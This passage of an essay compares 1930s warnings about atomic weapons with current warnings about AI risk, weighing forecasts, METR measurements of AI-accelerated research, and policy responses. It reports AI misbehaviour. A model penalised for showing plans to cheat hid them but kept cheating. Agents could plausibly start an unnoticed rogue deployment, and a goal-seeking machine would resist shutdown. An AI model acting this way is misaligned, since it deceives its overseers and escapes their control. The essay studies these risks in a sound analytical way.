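The least reliable figure is the chance that the search would succeed. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was better with ideas than with experiments, and that he wanted to start the search with elements far from uranium in the periodic table. If the chance of success were only one in four, the search would still be worth about £14,000 to someone who put the chance that the warning was sound at 5.7 per cent, but less than it cost to someone who ignored the marks and stayed at one in 200. The £1 million is also doubtful, because a discovery in London in 1935 might soon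 have reached Berlin, and its value to Britain could have been negative.

Even cheap tests become expensive when there are thousands of proposals. Britain's wartime inventions board received 10,957 in six months, and spending £2,000 on each would have cost almost £22 million. If one proposal in a thousand was any good, the average test would have had an expected benefit of £800, less than its cost. For a proposal with both marks, the chance would rise to 1.2 per cent. That is too low to justify believing the proposal, but high enough to justify testing it, since the expected benefit would be about £9,500.

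The two marks matter less than the starting odds, however. Eighteen of Mazur's 31 health warnings were true. A warning that started at those odds and had the same two marks would have a 94 per cent chance of being true. Most of the disagreement about whether officials should have listened to Szilard is over whether he belonged with the health researchers or the wartime inventors, which was a matter of judgement.

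Officials sometimes skip the middle option even when someone proposes it. In March 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey had died of swine flu, the American government's vaccine advisers met, and one suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never properly discussed this, although its chairman and a few members apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. The American government still vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but officials received reports of a rare nerve disease in vaccinated people, some of whom died.

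Hansen and Tickner nevertheless think the original decision was defensible, because a similar virus had killed tens of millions in 1918 and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. They are right to judge the decision on what the advisers knew in March. Carrying on unchanged after the experiment on the volunteers is harder to defend.

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning, a harm the calculation leaves out. Researchers long found little evidence of this. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a more recent study, says there are hints in much of the research that false alarms make people reluctant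 to heed warnings. But according to Prepare Center's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a false alarm can improve awareness if officials use it to teach people about the hazard.

People can learn how reliable tornado warnings are because they come every year, but the public of 1935 had no such experience with atomic warnings. A failed search through the elements would have embarrassed Szilard and perhaps Lindemann, whereas needlessly evacuating a city on Szilard's word would have discredited the physicists who came after him. That is another reason to keep the response to an unlikely warning small and unpublicized.

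### Famous because it came true

People remember Soddy's address because of Hiroshima. If uranium gave off too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, the documents from 1915 to 1935 could be exactly the same, but hardly anyone would look them up. Wellerstein made a similar point about Szilard when he suggested to Grace that a visionary may be "a crank who later turns out to be correct".

The same problem affects anyone who studies successful predictions. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader who commented on Clarke's article in The Penn Gazette, imagined writing a blog for every major city in the world and predicting an economic collapse in each. A few of the blogs would be right, but nobody should consider him a genius for that. Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection to the book's story of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. He says thousands of equally competent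 people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and he ignores most of them because their good warnings look too much like their mistaken ones.

Selection explains less about the atomic warnings than it does about the bank. Only a few dozen prominent physicists and chemists worked in the field, and several of them raised the possibility of an atomic weapon without any obvious incentive to frighten people. Their guesses did not number in the thousands. But they also made predictions about producing helium from hydrogen, gold from mercury and the origin of cosmic rays, and historians of the bomb have little reason to mention the ones that failed.

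Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to rate its ending as more likely given the facts, and the details that led to it as more relevant. Readers who know about uranium do the same with Szilard's patent when they skip over the double neutrons and focus on the critical thickness.

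The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended. Mazur came close by taking his 31 controversies from a list that somebody else had drawn up years earlier. Nobody seems to have done this for predictions about physics, although the material exists in the printed addresses of the British Association. The eight claims examined here were chosen because they were famous, absurd or convenient for comparison, so they cannot show how likely a scientist who warned of a new weapon in 1935 was to be right. They can still show that a test for telling sound warnings from false ones fails, since one clear exception is enough.

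## What does the episode suggest about judging present warnings about AI?

People who warn about AI have been answering sceptics with the story of Rutherford and Szilard since at least 2014. That year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in *Of myths and moonshine* against critics who thought that machines as clever as people were centuries away. Russell (2014) pointed out that Szilard had thought of the chain reaction the day after Rutherford called atomic power moonshine, so something an authority calls impossible may turn out to be possible within hours. He thought a convincing argument for a more than tiny risk was reason enough to take the risk seriously, but he did not claim that the story proved AI would end the world.

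In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell went further and wrote that nuclear energy had gone from impossible to "essentially solved" in under a day. Szilard had solved much less than that. He knew of no element that could sustain the reaction, and the first reactor ran nine years after his walk.

### Fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more elaborate case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it respectable to leave. He argued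 that no event would do this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, because experts would always be able to explain away the latest advance.

Yudkowsky took part of his evidence from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also wrote that Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi ran one. This matches what Fermi told Rabi, that there was a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction. But Fermi said this before anyone had counted the neutrons from fission, and within weeks he was helping to count them.

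Yudkowsky treated Rutherford less fairly. Rutherford had done a calculation, which was right about proton beams, but Yudkowsky suggested that Rutherford's remark came from a feeling that splitting atoms was laborious. He also wrote that Rutherford had dismissed energy from fission, which nobody knew of in 1933.

The discovery of fission was also closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky's argument allows. Within a day, Oppenheimer went from calling fission impossible to talking about bombs, because he could see the pulses on a screen. But the discovery alarmed only nuclear physicists, and Bohr, Tizard and Churchill all later found reasons, some of them good, to doubt the prospect of a bomb. Yudkowsky is right that people can argue for a long time about signs of danger.

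He also described a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that general intelligence was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would reach 80 per cent on the Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. A few months later a program reached about 70 per cent.

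This is a good way to find out whether a sceptic has a real model of the subject, but not whether the model covers everything. Rutherford could easily have passed by saying that no beam of protons would return more energy than it used. He would have been right for much longer than two years, but the questioner would have learned nothing about neutrons from his answer.

### How much is a denial worth?

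Like Russell, Ord concludes that when prominent experts dismiss ideas, their dismissals "provide much less evidence against them than you might think". As support, he says that leading scientists have ridiculed many ideas in technology shortly before they came true.

That history also includes many ideas that leading scientists ridiculed and that proved false, such as the death ray. As an invented example, suppose experts dismiss 90 per cent of the startling ideas that later succeed and 99 per cent of those that fail. A dismissal then multiplies the odds that an idea will succeed by 90/99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. Russell and Ord are right that denial offers little reassurance, but denial doesn't support an idea either, and the Rutherford story sometimes gives people the impression that it does.

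Experts' reasons for denying a danger matter more than the denial itself. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell reviewed the reasons he had heard. Some were very poor, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Others said that people could always switch off a dangerous machine. Russell answered that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

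Those denials are closer to Aston's joke about the apelike ancestor who complained about cooked food, and none resembles Rutherford's calculation. Russell showed in his replies that the sceptics had not ruled out the danger, but he could not show in 2019 that anyone would build a machine capable of resisting.

Newspapers and journals have dismissed the danger on other grounds. Price (2023), a philosopher, objected to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and to a *Washington Post* article that called the risk purely hypothetical. In 1935 the chain reaction and the burning of the atmosphere were both purely hypothetical, and only the first proved possible, so calling a risk hypothetical doesn't show whether the warning is sound.

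### Ord's lessons and his caution

Ord presents the history of the bomb as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not a map. He warns against drawing lessons too closely from one case and suggests studying others, including radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. Several of his lessons concern how people handle a dangerous technology once they take it seriously.

People can mean opposite things by a "conservative" assumption. In 1939 Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, including at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. To be conservative, AI researchers assumed that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety researchers assumed that it would. The first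 approach is reasonable for deciding what to publish as a result, and the second for deciding what to prepare for.

Another lesson concerns mistakes that nobody rechecked. British and German physicists mismeasured graphite and ruled it out as a moderator. Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor needed an even mixture of uranium and graphite, and learned from spies in 1943 that it didn't. None of these errors was hard to correct, but each greatly delayed a programme.

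Ord's lesson about spying is the most directly relevant to AI. He estimates that a rival would get key ideas within about two months to two years, even from a site as well guarded as Los Alamos. A developer who plans to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards may therefore have almost no lead over rivals in which to make it safe. Ord acknowledges that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, especially the many Western scientists sympathetic to communism.

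In 2022 he also said the cases differed in major ways. The world was not on the brink of total war and AI was not a weapon, so he hoped there would be less of an arms race. That hope looks weaker now, because companies can race each other without a war. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) reports Russell's account of a conversation with the head of a large AI company, who was frightened of losing control of the technology but said he could not slow down because competitors would overtake him.

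### The case against the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the bomb is the wrong precedent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, slowed by organisations' habits and safety rules. They also expect people to keep control of it by ordinary means. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI.

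The argument is strong for hospitals, law firms and factories, but weaker for AI companies that use AI to do their own research, since they do not have to wait for customers to reorganise anything. Most of the alarm in late 2026 is about this use of AI.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There is no record of similar events to count, as there is for asteroid impacts, and no theory from which to calculate the chance, so the estimates are only feelings put into numbers. The same was true of Lindemann's "hundred to one" for Szilard's invention, but keeping the patent secret took so little effort that the exact odds did not matter. An unreliable probability is adequate for a decision like that, but it is a bad basis for one that requires a large sacrifice.

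### Where the two cases differ

By 1903 anyone with radium and some ice could measure how much energy the radium gave off. There is no such measurement for the danger of AI, only scores on tests of what models can do. Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026) that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe, but that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an aircraft. The tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as rising fast and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

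Fission was also a single discovery, which physicists in several countries could confirm in an afternoon, whereas AI improves gradually over many releases. Sceptics may never see a single result comparable to Frisch's pulses, and those who change their minds gradually will find it hard to say what persuaded them.

An atomic bomb destroys a city only if someone decides to drop it. Some warnings about AI likewise concern what criminals or governments will do with it. Others concern a system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its makers'. The nearest parallel to those is the fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the air, a disaster nobody would have chosen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could answer that fear by exaggerating the danger at every doubtful step and still finding a large margin of safety. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for AI, because no theory sets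 an upper limit on what a more capable model might do.

The biggest difference is in who gives the warnings. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the leading nuclear physics laboratory, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Today people inside the leading AI laboratories say that dangerously powerful AI can be built and that the prospect frightens them. In May 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too.

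A company that calls its AI dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful, so its warning should not be assumed to be as reliable as a confession. In 1933, the president of MIT similarly found talk of boundless energy useful when he had a large generator to promote. Scientific standing was a poor guide then, and there is no obvious reason why it should be a better one now. But AI companies have unpublished data, which nobody had in 1933, so their warnings are most useful when they let outsiders examine it.

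Russell himself has moved towards this kind of evidence. He has been warning about AI since the 1990s, and according to Air Mail's *The View from Here* (2026), nobody much listened. In early 2026 he accused the companies' executives of playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). An official who hears that accusation in 2026 has less need of the Rutherford story than one in 2014 did, because experts are no longer united in denying the danger.

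### Three warnings and a reassurance

In judging the claims of 1935, it helps somewhat to ask whether a warning named the specific step still missing and how much of it critics had refuted. "AI is dangerous" is too broad to test in either way. It contains at least three claims, which should be judged separately, and the sceptics' own forecast should be broken down and tested in the same way.

| Claim | What people have observed | Missing step | What the other side has refuted |
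|---|---|---|---|
| People will use AI to do great harm | AI-assisted break-ins to computer systems | For biological weapons, help that works outside a test | Little |
| People will lose control of AI | Worrying behaviour in tests and inside companies | A system that can evade control and keep doing so | Some crude versions |
| AI will outdo the best AI researchers in 2027 | Faster progress at one company | Improvement that sustains itself | Earlier dates, not the general idea |
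| AI will change things slowly, over decades | The slow spread of past inventions | None | Not the argument about ordinary businesses |

Warnings about misuse are the easiest to judge, because some misuse has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. According to the report, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Its output also included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

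A warning like this belongs with the air-raid forecasts, not with Szilard's patent, because it depends on estimating how much worse a known danger will get rather than on believing in an undiscovered process. British planners extrapolated from a few raids and predicted more than forty times as many deaths as occurred. Extrapolating from a few AI-assisted attacks could produce an equally large error. But the planners were right that bombers would come, and the shelters were worth having.

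Warnings about **loss of control** were at first more like Soddy's. Russell's argument that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off is general, and for years nobody had a machine to test it on, but that has begun to change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

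"Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications. A few agents running unnoticed for a while is far from a system that nobody can stop, much as Cockcroft and Walton's splitting of lithium was far from a working power station.

Reassuring results are hard to interpret too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning its plans but often kept cheating. Unlike uranium, a model may behave differently when it is being observed, so a good test result is weaker evidence than a good measurement was in 1939.

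By the two marks, the warning about loss of control has moved from Soddy's position towards Szilard's, because researchers can now say what is missing and look for it. They have not found it, and the critics have not shown that it cannot exist.

### Dates

The record of the 1930s gives no reason to trust anyone's dates, and AI forecasters have struggled with theirs. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress runs out of control. To its credit, the group has checked its own predictions in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario. Within months, the group moved its dates earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

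| Forecast made in | What the group said |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Progress is at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace; at that rate, the same change would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's middle date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
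| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses" and said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they discarded the result. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR's figures implied AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November.

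They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods draw on one company's data, so the estimates aren't independent, and neither were Birkenhead's and Churchill's views about hydrogen.

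Researchers in the field have given much later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the combined answers, the chance that machines would outperform people at every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that machines could take over every occupation reached 50% only by 2116. Yudkowsky had cited a similar gap in an earlier survey, 44 years versus 121, as a sign that the researchers had no real basis for an estimate. The 2023 survey also came three years before METR's findings, so some of the researchers may have changed their estimates since.

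Changing one's mind when the evidence changes is honest, as it was when Paneth and Peters withdrew their claim to have made helium, but it does not make the new date right. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then sharply earlier within a year, which gives a reader good reason to take 2027 seriously as a possibility but little reason to plan for that year alone.

### What would count as secondary neutrons?

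Until 1939, no one had found a reaction that released more neutrons than it used. The equivalent for the 2027 forecasts is AI research that improves AI enough to keep itself going without more people or computers. METR has come closest to looking for it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks METR staff spent inside the company.

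According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores are on a single scale on which Anthropic combines many tests. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

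Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, has explained why doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve partly through better methods and partly through larger computers. If AI speeds up only the methods, and methods used to supply a share *f* of all progress, then doubling the total means that methods must improve

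*s* = 1 + 1/*f*

times as fast. When *f* is two-thirds, *s* is 2.5, and when *f* is a half, *s* is 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, the work has to speed up by *s*², which is about six to nine times. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up and puts it at four to nine. She then raises this to about ten, because new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

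Staff's own accounts of how AI affects their work should be treated cautiously. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time thought they had worked 20 per cent faster, but they had worked 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research.

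Even if the doubling is real, it is not yet a chain reaction. Suppose that each unit of progress lets AI add a further *k* units. The total from one unit of human effort is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

which is the sum that applied to neutrons. A doubled pace needs a *k* of only 0.5, and the AI Futures Project's factor of 1.7 needs about 0.4. Szilard's hollow ball, with a wall slightly too thin to sustain a reaction, would have multiplied the neutrons a thousand times and still gone dead when he removed the source.

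This model is crude, and it leaves out Cotra's worry that *k* can rise with every better AI model, whereas a lump of uranium has a fixed *k*. A *k* of 0.8 would mean progress at five times the human pace, and 0.9 would mean ten times. *k* could also fall, as ideas become scarcer or experiments have to wait for computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, lists among its conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the acceleration, but this isn't a measurement of *k*.

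If METR's guess about the cause is right, AI progress produces more AI progress, just as neutrons from one fission can cause others. Nobody has shown that this effect is strong enough to sustain itself. Physicists were in much the same position in spring 1939, when they knew that fission released neutrons but not whether a pile of natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi settled that in December 1942.

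The biggest difference between the two cases is who can check the evidence. Other laboratories could repeat the neutron experiments with equipment they already owned. Anthropic removed from METR's report what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Szilard wanted secrecy for the same reason, and his colleagues had a good answer, which was that scientists find their mistakes through open criticism.

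Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration in advance as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, with AI as the plausible cause. Setting a threshold beforehand is a sensible response to the lack of an agreed warning signal, but people still disagree about whether this one has been met. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

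### Precautions, tests and a pause

Lindemann's rule was that a precaution is worth taking if the chance of the danger multiplied by the harm exceeds the cost. It needs one more term. If *e* is the share of the harm that the precaution would actually prevent, the test is

*peH* > *c*

The secret patent's *e* was close to zero, since other physicists could have the same idea. Ord finds that the patent had very few strategic consequences. It played no part in alerting Britain to atomic weapons in 1939, and because it was secret, it did not help other countries either.

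Anthropic took a comparable step in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards around its model Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that it could. This is Lindemann's reasoning, but with a better *e*, because the safeguards blocked a particular use of an existing product. They did not affect other companies' models. Protecting a model's files from theft is another precaution of this kind. Lifland and colleagues fear that China could steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher and perhaps the model itself.

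Today's counterpart of Szilard's £2,000 search is paying people outside the AI companies to test models and measure the pace of research. Ord wishes the Manhattan Project had set up a separate team to argue that the atmosphere might burn. METR now does something like this, but its assessment at Anthropic involved only about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is very little compared with what the companies spend, and the most alarming forecasts depend on this measurement.

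A pause would be far more expensive. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to stop and then governments to reach an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their makers intend), also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The article also has a section on the many people who disagree. Unlike the bishop of Ripon in 1927, those calling for a pause can say which research should stop, but they share his difficulty in making everyone obey. If one company stopped alone, the main effect would be to reduce its market share.

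If *H* is the death of everyone, almost any *p* seems to justify almost any precaution. That is a reason to distrust the calculation, which would also have justified closing every physics laboratory in 1922, when Aston mentioned that the oceans might detonate. Asking for a testable missing step gives some protection against this, because it favours doing the tests first and taking drastic measures only if the result is positive. But there may not be time to wait for a result. Szilard's search could have taken years without making anything worse, whereas if self-sustaining AI research can arrive within months of the first clear sign, a government that has not prepared a pause before that sign appears may be too late to arrange one.

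Governments have mostly responded to warnings about AI by requiring developers to disclose information. California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny, with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. The audits begin in 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027.
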